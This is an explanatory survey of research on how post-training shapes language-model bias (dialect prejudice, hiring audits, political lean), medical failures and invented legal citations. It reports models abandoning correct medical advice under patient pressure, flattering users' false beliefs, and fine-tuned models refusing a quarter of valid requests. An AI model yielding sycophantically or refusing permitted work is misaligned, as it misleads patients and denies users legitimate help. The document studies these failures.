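"Bias" covers several faults, and training affects them differently. A model may openly insult or stereotype a group, or it may associate the group with bad traits only when the group isn't named. It may also favour some job applicants over others who are equally qualified, or lean towards one side in politics. Training after pretraining has reduced open hostility, but hidden associations mostly remain. In hiring tests, this training tends to help women and Black applicants and hurt older and disabled applicants. It also moves political answers to the left.

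Most of this evidence compares a pretrained model with the finished chatbot, so it measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The few studies that separate the two usually find that preference training changed little.

### Stereotypes learned in pretraining

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on CrowS-Pairs and Winogender, two datasets of paired sentences that can reveal stereotypes. They counted a model as unbiased if it gave both sentences in a pair the same probability. By this measure, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it scored as more biased when the prompt asked for respectful answers.

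However, the measure is flawed because it ignores which sentence the model favours. It is the entropy of the two probabilities, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split in either direction. A model that becomes more certain therefore scores as more biased even if it favours stereotypes no more often than before. Ouyang and colleagues thought this had happened with the respectful prompts.

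*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked a bias score across hundreds of saved copies of open models. The score is above 50% when a model favours the stereotyped sentence more often than not. For an Olmo 2 model with a billion parameters, the score rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining. It then stayed nearly flat through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with small shifts for some kinds of stereotype.

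The model's preference for a stereotype also tended to be stronger when the stereotype's words appeared together more often in the pretraining text. Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers should tackle bias during pretraining, but their results don't show a simple way to do it. Removing Reddit from one model's training data brought its gender scores closer to neutral on two benchmarks, but its race scores moved in opposite directions on the two.

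These benchmarks measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability to. A chatbot may never write either sentence, so its score can stay the same even if its responses to users change a lot.

### Judging people by their dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested language models for racial prejudice without mentioning race. They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which people hear recordings in two dialects and describe the speakers. They put tweets in African American English (another name for African American Language), such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", into prompts like "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy". They repeated this with each tweet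 in standard American English, so that only the dialect differed. They also compared tweets in the two dialects that did not match in meaning, which is less controlled but closer to real use.

Of the 12 models tested, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained on human feedback. Their top five adjectives were all positive, such as "brilliant", when the prompt named African Americans, but all negative, such as "lazy" and "suspicious", for speakers of African American English. Tests with Appalachian English and garbled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard English could not explain the results.

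The researchers also had the models match the people who wrote the tweets with jobs. The models matched standard English with jobs such as professor and economist, and the dialect with less prestigious ones such as cook and guard. In mock trials where a tweet from the defendant was the only evidence, the models chose conviction 68.7% of the time for the dialect and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for the dialect and 22.8% for standard English. No court decides cases this way, but the tests show that dialect alone can change a model's decision.

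To estimate the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the top adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group. For the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. (The figure of −0.22 is from the preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. The journal version omits the minus sign, which doesn't fit the statistical test it reports.)

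The gap between open and hidden attitudes therefore widened because the open ones improved. The article also suggests that models trained on human feedback have stronger hidden prejudice, but the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 was not significant either. GPT-3.5 had also been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters' preferences.

*Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) tested preference training more directly by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in three ways, including DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model. The model's associations with the dialect hardly changed, while its associations with named racial groups changed more. The results were similar with longer training, with other preference datasets and with a Mistral model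 as the starting point.

The researchers also translated about 75,000 of the comparisons into African American English, in case the model had seen too little of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that the dialect makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major datasets. Training on the translations somewhat strengthened the model's associations between the dialect and traits of all kinds, but the overall pattern remained.

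Before preference training, the Llama model linked both very bad and very good traits with the dialect and neutral ones with standard English, so the pattern was not simple hostility. The experiments updated only a small set of added parameters, using preference data that was not designed to correct attitudes to dialect. They show that ordinary safety comparisons don't remove this bias, but a dataset designed to remove it might do better.

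### Hidden associations in models that pass open tests

Psychologists measure hidden bias in people by timing how quickly they pair groups with good or bad words. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the idea for chatbots. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes the test as giving a model two names, such as John and Sara, and having it assign words like "professional" and "kitchen" to them. Most models that passed tests for overt bias still paired names and words according to stereotypes.

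In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained and finished versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. When the models were asked whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or other negative ideas, the pretrained version gave a biased answer 49.6% of the time and the finished version 8.1%. When the models had to pair the words "black" and "white" with such ideas, the pretrained version paired "black" with the negative word 64.1% of the time and the finished version 91.4% (50% would be neutral).

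Some of the large increase in the second result may reflect the symbolism of colours rather than racism. When the prompt said that "black" and "white" meant colours, the finished model's rate was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%. Sun and colleagues argue instead that post-training taught the model to suppress racial stereotypes only when it recognises that a question is about race.

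Newer studies still find bias against dialects, though it is not always hidden. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found significant bias in 117 of 120 combinations in a word association test. When naming the dialect and using it had significantly different effects, naming it produced more bias 70% of the time. Hofmann and colleagues found the reverse for race. This may be because developers trained their models to speak well of African Americans but not of Bavarian speakers.

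The form of the question also affects how much bias a model shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model compared two versions of a tweet than when it rated each separately. This is a concern for hiring tools that rank applicants by comparing them. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering reduces implicit social bias in some cases.

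### Who gets the interview

In a hiring audit, researchers send a model applications that differ only in a name, a date or a stated characteristic, as economists have long done with human employers. Three large audits from 2026 found the same usual direction of bias in recent models.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, stated race, gender and disability on the résumé and had each model choose between two applicants. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, also had models choose between two applicants, but signalled race and gender through names and age through graduation dates. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used names and had models accept or reject one applicant at a time.

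| Audit | Women | Black applicants | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Shen and Thaler, 20 finished models | Chosen 13% more often | Chosen 8% more often | Disabled applicants chosen 6% less often |
| Bone and colleagues, 10 finished models | +3.1 points | +1.2 points | Older applicants −5.7 points |
| Gao, Jiang and Yan, models released since 2024 | From no clear gap to +5.8 points | From no clear gap to +3.0 points | Not tested |

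The models' biases are smaller than those of human employers, except for gender. In past experiments that Wang, Shen and Thaler cite, employers gave 32% fewer positive responses to Black applicants and 41% fewer to disabled ones, but 4% more to women. The direction of bias can also depend on the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times more likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less than otherwise identical men.

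Averages can also hide differences within a group. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. Wang, Shen and Thaler, however, found no significant interaction between race and gender. *Linguistic Triggers* also cites an experiment in which people followed a biased model's recommendations up to 90% of the time, so a human reviewer may not correct the model's bias.

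Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten post-trained models with their pretrained versions. Post-training multiplied the advantages of women and Black applicants by about five and the penalty for disability by about two and a half. But the pretrained models had barely responded to anything on the résumés, and post-training also multiplied the weight of every qualification by 3.4 to 4.5. Disability therefore reduced an applicant's chance of selection more after post-training, but it counted for less relative to education or experience than it had before.

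Bone and colleagues also compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of ten models. Post-training lowered the callback rate of older applicants by 3.6 points on average relative to younger ones, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. The average shift towards Black applicants came almost entirely from two models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4. Their pretrained versions had disadvantaged Black applicants by about 7 points, and post-training nearly eliminated the gap. But it also introduced a 10-point penalty for older applicants and a 4-point advantage for women in Granite 4.

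Agreement between models creates a further problem. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models would usually prefer the rival. The pretrained models shut out 5.6% of applicants, and the finished models shut out 17.3%. Most of this increase came from agreement about qualifications, but the finished models shut out 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones.

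Many researchers suspect that safety training overcorrects. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases in six models found 22 cases of gender bias, all in favour of women, and 21 of racial or ethnic bias, all in favour of minorities. The paper suggests that RLHF or AI feedback may have overcorrected. Gao, Jiang and Yan found that GPT-3.5, the only 2023 model they tested, favoured white applicants by 2.1 points and men by 1.9, while later models did not. They also suggest that changes in post-training explain the difference. But GPT-3.5 was trained on human feedback too, so human feedback alone doesn't reverse the bias.

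Bone and colleagues' results for Olmo 3 are the best evidence on which training stage is responsible, because Olmo 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage. The figures give the effect of each characteristic on the callback rate, in percentage points.

| Stage | Black applicants | Women | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | +2.0 | +2.6 | −5.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.4 | +2.6 | −10.1 |
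| DPO | −0.2 | +2.3 | −9.4 |
| Final model | −0.1 | +2.4 | −9.3 |

DPO barely changed any of the three. The advantage for women was already there after pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning doubled the penalty for age. These results come from only one model, and preference training might matter more in others, but they don't support the idea that raters' preferences caused the overcorrection.

The fine-tuning data may also help explain the penalty for disability. Wang, Shen and Thaler examined about 110,000 safety examples from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Disability came up slightly less often than gender or race, but examples with arguments for equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. The researchers did not train a model on more balanced data to test whether this imbalance caused the penalty.

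### Political answers

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the distribution of their answers with that of the American public. Some of the models were only pretrained, and others had also been trained on human feedback through supervised or reinforcement learning. The study is best known for finding that some of the models trained on human feedback leaned left.

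Later studies that compared pretrained models with their finished versions also found a stronger political lean in the finished versions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), three pretrained models scored near the political centre, and their finished versions scored near the position of strong Democrats. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) measured how much more positively models wrote about Joe Biden than about Donald Trump. The gap was 0.127 for pretrained models and 0.184 for finished ones on neutral questions, and it grew from 0.012 to 0.117 on questions about the negative side of the candidates' policies.

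A pretrained model's position in the political centre may be weak evidence of its politics. The three pretrained models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers and were at least as inconsistent as the median voter. Random answers would also average out to the centre. A fourth pretrained model's answers depended entirely on the order of the options, so the researchers excluded it. One effect of post-training may be to make a weak political lean consistent enough to measure.

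Questionnaires have other limits. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that post-training moved models left, but most of the finished models scored differently on two questionnaires. Even the most slanted models were well short of extreme. Few people ask a chatbot to fill in a political survey, and its answers to one may not match the slant of a summary or explanation it writes.

None of these comparisons separates the effect of preference training from that of supervised fine-tuning. Raters' choices could contribute to the left lean, but the reward models Fulay and colleagues trained only on true and false statements usually leaned left too.

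### What a rater can't see in one answer

A common explanation for these mixed results is that raters remove the bias they can see. They can spot a slur in a single answer, but unequal treatment shows up only when answers to different prompts are compared, and a preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in score within each pair, so ordinary comparisons never directly penalise a model for treating an applicant named Emily better than one named Lakisha. They can do so indirectly if raters consistently know which decision is right for each applicant.

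Gao, Jiang and Yan tested GPT-3.5 on 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a typically white name and the other a typically Black name. The model gave both applicants the same decision in 94% of the pairs. In the rest, it favoured the white applicant 953 times and the Black applicant 443 times. The bias is obvious in the totals, but a rater would struggle to notice it even if they saw both applications in each pair. Someone who checked 20 pairs would expect to find about one difference, and nearly a third of the differences favour the Black applicant.

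Hofmann and colleagues give a related explanation. Developers filter out open racism and raters mark it down because people generally know about it, but few people know about prejudice against a dialect. Common preference datasets also contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects equally. Kumar and colleagues showed, using phrases about race and gender, that such examples can work, at least for reward models.

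Sun and colleagues came closest to testing part of this explanation. They took the internal activations that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced for "black" and "white" in a prompt explicitly about race, and inserted them while the model did the word-pairing task. The rate of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This supports the idea that post-training taught the model to avoid biased answers when it recognises that a prompt is about race, but it doesn't show that the model learned to do so as a result of raters seeing only single answers.

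The hiring results fit the explanation less well. Post-training changed the treatment of women, Black applicants and older people by a few percentage points, a difference no rater could have seen in a single answer. Such changes may be side effects of the fine-tuning examples, or of what the model learned from behaviour raters could see, such as speaking well of some groups.

None of these studies has run a direct test, which would train the same model twice. In one version, raters would compare answers in the usual way. In the other, they would also see how the model answered the same prompt with a different name or dialect.

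## Failures in medicine

A chatbot can give bad medical advice because it lacks medical knowledge, because it agrees with a mistaken user, or because the user left out something important. Preference training is a likely cause mainly when the model can answer correctly but agrees with the mistaken user anyway.

### Letters the models should have refused to write

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this using drugs with both a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen. The same group had already found that the models could match such names almost perfectly. The researchers asked five models to write a persuasive letter warning that a drug under one name had new side effects and urging people to take it under the other name instead. A model that applied that matching ability would refuse, because both names refer to the same drug.

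GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47, and Llama 3 70B refused most often, 21 times. When the prompt said the models could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 times and GPT-4o 31 times. When the prompt also told them to recall how the two names were related, each refused 47 times and gave the right reason.

Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good refusals written by larger models. On cancer drugs that were not in the training data, refusals rose from 12% to 100% for GPT-4o mini and from 30% to 99% for Llama. The models also got better at refusing similar requests about singers, writers and places. However, GPT-4o mini fulfilled 15 of 20 valid requests, such as letters about real drug recalls, and Llama fulfilled 12. The researchers consider this a successful balance, but a product that turned down a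 quarter or more of valid requests would frustrate its users.

A lack of knowledge can't explain the original failure. Chen and colleagues attribute it to training that puts helpfulness first. But they tested only finished models, so they can't separate the effect of raters' preferences from that of supervised fine-tuning, which also teaches a model to follow instructions. The prompt also mattered, since adding two instructions prevented most of the failures in the larger models.

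All five models date from 2024 or earlier. In a comparable test by Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (*The Patient Is Always Right?*, 2026), a simulated patient insisted on having an invented disease, such as "Avernex syndrome". Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it as the leading diagnosis, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations and Gemma 3 27B, an older open model, in half.

### Patients who insist

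Manoranjan and colleagues recount the case of Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025 a chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment, even after two doctors contradicted the chatbot, which had misdescribed a study they had written. He relented too late and died of the cancer. The chatbot both gave him false information and reinforced his belief, so the case doesn't show which did more harm.

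Experiments can separate a lack of medical knowledge from yielding to the patient by first checking what a model advises without pressure. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a patient defends an unsafe belief over five messages, and a physician checked the safe advice for each. Across 20 mostly open models, only 5.9% of first answers supported the unsafe belief. That share rose to 58.5% after the patient appealed to personal experience and to 75.7% by the last message. The models could usually give the safe advice but abandoned it under pressure. Instructing them not to be sycophantic lowered the share of answers supporting the unsafe belief, averaged over all five messages, from 58% to 44%.

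Models can give in to a patient's demands even when they have been given the correct guideline. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models the relevant guideline and had a simulated emergency patient demand an unnecessary scan, antibiotic or opioid over ten exchanges. Two models never agreed, while at least one always did. Overall, the models agreed most often to the scan (44%) and least often to the opioid (27%), whose dangers are more obvious. Most, if not all, of these models had been through preference training, so such training evidently doesn't make giving in inevitable.

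When challenged, models can give up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, which makes their tendency to yield more worrying. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, challenged ten models four times on each of 1,000 questions about medical research. GPT-5 abandoned 88% of its correct answers but only 68% of its incorrect ones. Part of this gap may arise because the models tended to choose the answer "maybe" and then keep it. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, though it gave up most of both.

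Manoranjan and colleagues tested newer models on 1,391 cases rewritten in the patient's own voice. The patient named a disease and insisted on it in three more messages without adding any symptoms. The table shows results for four of the nine models. The first and last columns of figures cover patients who named a disease similar to the correct one.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis | Adopted an invented disease | Accuracy lost on exam cases (points) |
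|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 31.9 |
| MedGemma 27B | 48.3% | 26.2% | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% | About 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% | About 12 |

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that the larger models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also occasionally gave in as pressure increased.

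Sycophancy explains only some of these changes. GPT-5.6 Luna switched to the similar disease in 15.7% of conversations, so most of its changes were to a third diagnosis. On average, the nine models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations when the patient disagreed without naming a disease. They seem to have treated the objection as evidence that they were wrong. Some diagnoses were also unstable without an objection. Luna dropped 19.5% of the diagnoses it had rated most certain even when the patient only asked a neutral question.

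Medical knowledge may help a model resist pressure to change its answer. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with additional medical training, gave in less often than Gemma in both this test and MedPRESS. But none of these researchers compared models before and after preference training. When Yang and colleagues did so with SycEval, the pretrained versions gave up correct answers more often than the finished ones, which is evidence that raters are not the only cause.

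### What the patient leaves out

Most people don't describe their symptoms the way an exam question does. In late 2024, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked four chatbots 222 short questions such as "How do I get rid of my headache?" for *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025). Physicians judged the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them.

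| Chatbot | Problematic answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (a few answers from 3.0) | 43.2% | 13.1% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash gave problematic answers 27.5% of the time. Only one physician judged each answer, and the researchers did not measure how often physicians' own written answers would be unsafe.

The most common fault was not asking for information the answer depended on. When asked about a constipated child, GPT-4o suggested water, which is dangerous for babies under six months. Another answer accepted a pregnant woman's self-diagnosis of sciatica without mentioning that back pain can be a sign of early labour. Some answers also contained plain errors, such as the claim that milk from a breast infected with herpes is safe for a baby. Preference training could encourage models to answer at once if raters prefer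 a full reply over one that first asks the child's age, but Draelos and colleagues did not test this.

The largest study with members of the public points to communication as the main problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

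Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, the figures were below 34.5% and below 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 69% of conversations. About 26 points of the 60-point fall from 95% to below 35% therefore arose during the conversation, and about 34 arose because participants left the condition out of their final answer. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models sometimes made mistakes too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar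 words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models in place of the human participants. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted which situations people found hard. The tests of insistent patients also used scripted or simulated ones, so they measure how models respond to pressure but not how often real patients receive bad advice.

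### Emergencies and the form of the answer

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) asked the chatbot to choose between four levels of urgency for 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

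The 64 responses covered only two conditions, each described with and without test results. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved an asthma attack. In one response, the model recognised a sign that the patient was not breathing well enough and then discounted it. The model made no such errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. It also recommended too much care in 65% of responses to minor problems, though it never sent those patients to an emergency department.

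Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the basic versions of the same cases to six other models. With the original prompt, the models underestimated the urgency of the emergencies 17% of the time. When they could answer in their own words, they did so 50% of the time, but every apparent error was advice to see someone the same day, which the four-level scale counted as too slow. Many answers also told the patient to seek emergency care if a further check gave a bad result. In a separate asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency option only 4 times out of 25 when it had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times in free text.

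The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, although Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself. The errors seem to come from how the model weighed the symptoms and from the required answer format. Agreement with the user may have contributed slightly in borderline cases. In those cases, the recommendation changed 13.3% of the time if family or friends had played down the symptoms and 3.3% of the time otherwise. Most of these changes stayed within the range physicians considered acceptable.

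### Mental-health crises

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis helpline. For a patient who had thought about a specific method of suicide, the banner appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, which were irrelevant to the danger, it appeared in none. The banner may depend on a separate safety system, in which case changing the model's preference data would not fix the problem.

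Chatbots' advice in a crisis is still usually incomplete. *Large language models for late-life depression* found complete crisis responses in 12 of 30 answers from ChatGPT, 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from the Chinese chatbot Doubao. A model's stated confidence is little help in spotting errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots underestimated 23 emergencies and reported high confidence in all 23 cases.

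Plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame GPT-4o's agreeableness for deaths and mental breakdowns. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the chatbot had validated his most harmful thoughts. OpenAI denied in its reply that ChatGPT had caused the death. Plaintiffs filed seven more suits in November, alleging among other things that OpenAI had released the model despite internal warnings about sycophancy. Chat transcripts can't show which part of a chatbot's training produced its replies.

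In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had retrained ChatGPT with the help of more than 170 mental-health experts. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Comparing the updated GPT-5 with its previous version better isolates the effect of the update. On an automatic test, the share of acceptable answers rose from 77% to 91% between those two versions. Even the clinicians often disagreed about which answers were acceptable. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did.

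Controlled experiments give better evidence about training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer made more errors, and that the effect was greater when users stated a false belief. Raters might well reward warmth, but the models in this experiment were trained for it directly, not through raters' choices.

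Agreement could also harm people who aren't in immediate danger. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, argue that chatbots may interfere with a treatment in which patients face a fear without seeking reassurance. Unlike a relative, who eventually tires of being asked whether the door is locked, a chatbot will answer as often as the patient asks. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet tested whether reassurance from a chatbot weakens the treatment.

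### Rubrics written by physicians

Ordinary preference data may contain little medical judgement. NVIDIA, for example, told its HelpSteer3 raters to skip requests for medical advice. Physicians can supply that judgement by writing rubrics, which developers can use to test or train a model.

The best-known example is OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria. Each of its 5,000 conversations, most of them written by language models, has its own list of criteria, each worth positive or negative points. A model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total.

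Draelos and colleagues object that HealthBench's rubrics penalise only the bad advice their writers thought to list, when there are endless ways to give bad advice. Suppose a parent asks about a constipated child, and the rubric gives 7 points for asking the child's age, 8 for warning against water for young babies and 5 for explaining when to see a doctor. It deducts 9 for recommending water without knowing the age. An answer that asks the age and explains when to see a doctor, but also recommends water, scores (7 + 5 − 9)/20, or 15%. If the physicians who wrote the rubric had not thought of the deduction, the same dangerous answer would score 60%.

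A criterion can also be too vague to grade an answer by. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leaves the judge to decide what is appropriate. An answer's good points can also offset its bad ones. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 criteria for each of 2,500 cases, partly addresses this by giving no credit to an answer that meets too few criteria. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) extends the approach to agents that act for patients, with 102 criteria reviewed by clinicians.

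When developers use a rubric as a reward, physicians' criteria replace raters' overall impressions. *ClinAlign* (2026) compared training on rubrics drafted by a model with training on the same rubrics after physicians had revised them. The drafts raised one HealthBench score by 16.0 points and the revised versions by 17.7, so most of the gain came without the physicians' revisions. Because HealthBench is itself a rubric test, some of the gain may reflect learning to write answers that suit rubrics.

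HealthBench Professional, a newer version, covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, and three or more physicians settle the criteria for each example, according to Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0%, and LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5. Sol's score includes a length correction, so the two may not be comparable. The companies that make these models have both since released newer ones.

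The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that on the original HealthBench, physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 scored higher than the physicians. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better care, because a long list of criteria favours thorough answers, which chatbots produce more easily than busy doctors do.

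Some evidence of benefit exists outside benchmarks. Draelos and colleagues mention press and social media reports of people who credit ChatGPT with identifying a child's spinal condition or sending them to hospital in time, as well as reports of dangerous reassurance. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviewed studies of dedicated triage tools, which may behave quite differently from general chatbots. The tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17% of cases, but none of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the tool. In one study, patients reached appropriate care faster during a surge of COVID-19.

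## Failures in law and finance

When a legal filing cites a case that doesn't exist, judges write down what went wrong, so these mistakes leave a public record. Most of them start with gaps in a model's knowledge of case law or a misread document, and they reach a court because nobody checked. Two experiments in finance show a different problem, in which a model's answer or advice shifts towards what suits the user or a supervisor.

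### Invented cases in court filings

The best-known ruling is *Mata v. Avianca*, from a federal court in New York in June 2023. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin summarises the case in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his public database of such rulings. Two lawyers suing the airline Avianca over a client's injury used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

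Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The fine was for more than the original mistake, because he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith through "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court".

Charlotin started the database in April 2025. It had 206 cases that July, according to MPR News (2025), and 1,455 by mid-May 2026. Robert (2026) reported the latest count, 2,334, on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. With a few exceptions, Charlotin lists a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI system, so errors that no judge noticed are missing. The database covers the United States best because American court records are easier to get. In Britain,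 the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

The number of new cases Charlotin records has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. The latest figures may still rise as more rulings come to light. The mistakes may also be getting harder to spot. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases then in the database, or 42%, involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. These errors are harder to catch than invented cases because a judge has to read the cited case, not just search for it.

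Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer, according to an analysis by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn quoted in Willison (2025). These people often can't afford a lawyer or a subscription to a legal database, so a free chatbot is attractive and its errors are hard to check.

Penalties for lawyers have grown since 2023. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports a costs order that an expert called the highest of its kind from any Canadian court or tribunal. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer from an insurance case over fictitious citations in three filings and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings,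 according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. Demir notes that California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and that Texas has proposed a similar duty for anyone who signs a filing.

### What chatbots knew about case law

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of the problem in *Large Legal Fictions*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 more than 800,000 questions about randomly chosen American federal cases. Some questions were simple, such as which judge wrote an opinion, and others asked whether two decisions agreed. On questions whose answers the researchers could check against existing records, error rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

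The pattern of errors suggests that the models had not learned much of the law. They did best on Supreme Court cases and worst on cases from the lowest federal courts, whose decisions people discuss less. Among Supreme Court cases, three of the four models had sharply lower error rates only on roughly the most prominent tenth. When asked whether two decisions agreed, the models did little better than chance.

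The models also tended to say that any case they were asked about was real, even if it was invented, so a lawyer could not have verified a model's citation by asking the model to confirm it. This differs from the letters about Tylenol and acetaminophen, where the models had the necessary knowledge but overrode it, because a model that can't tell a real case from an invented one lacks the knowledge to answer correctly.

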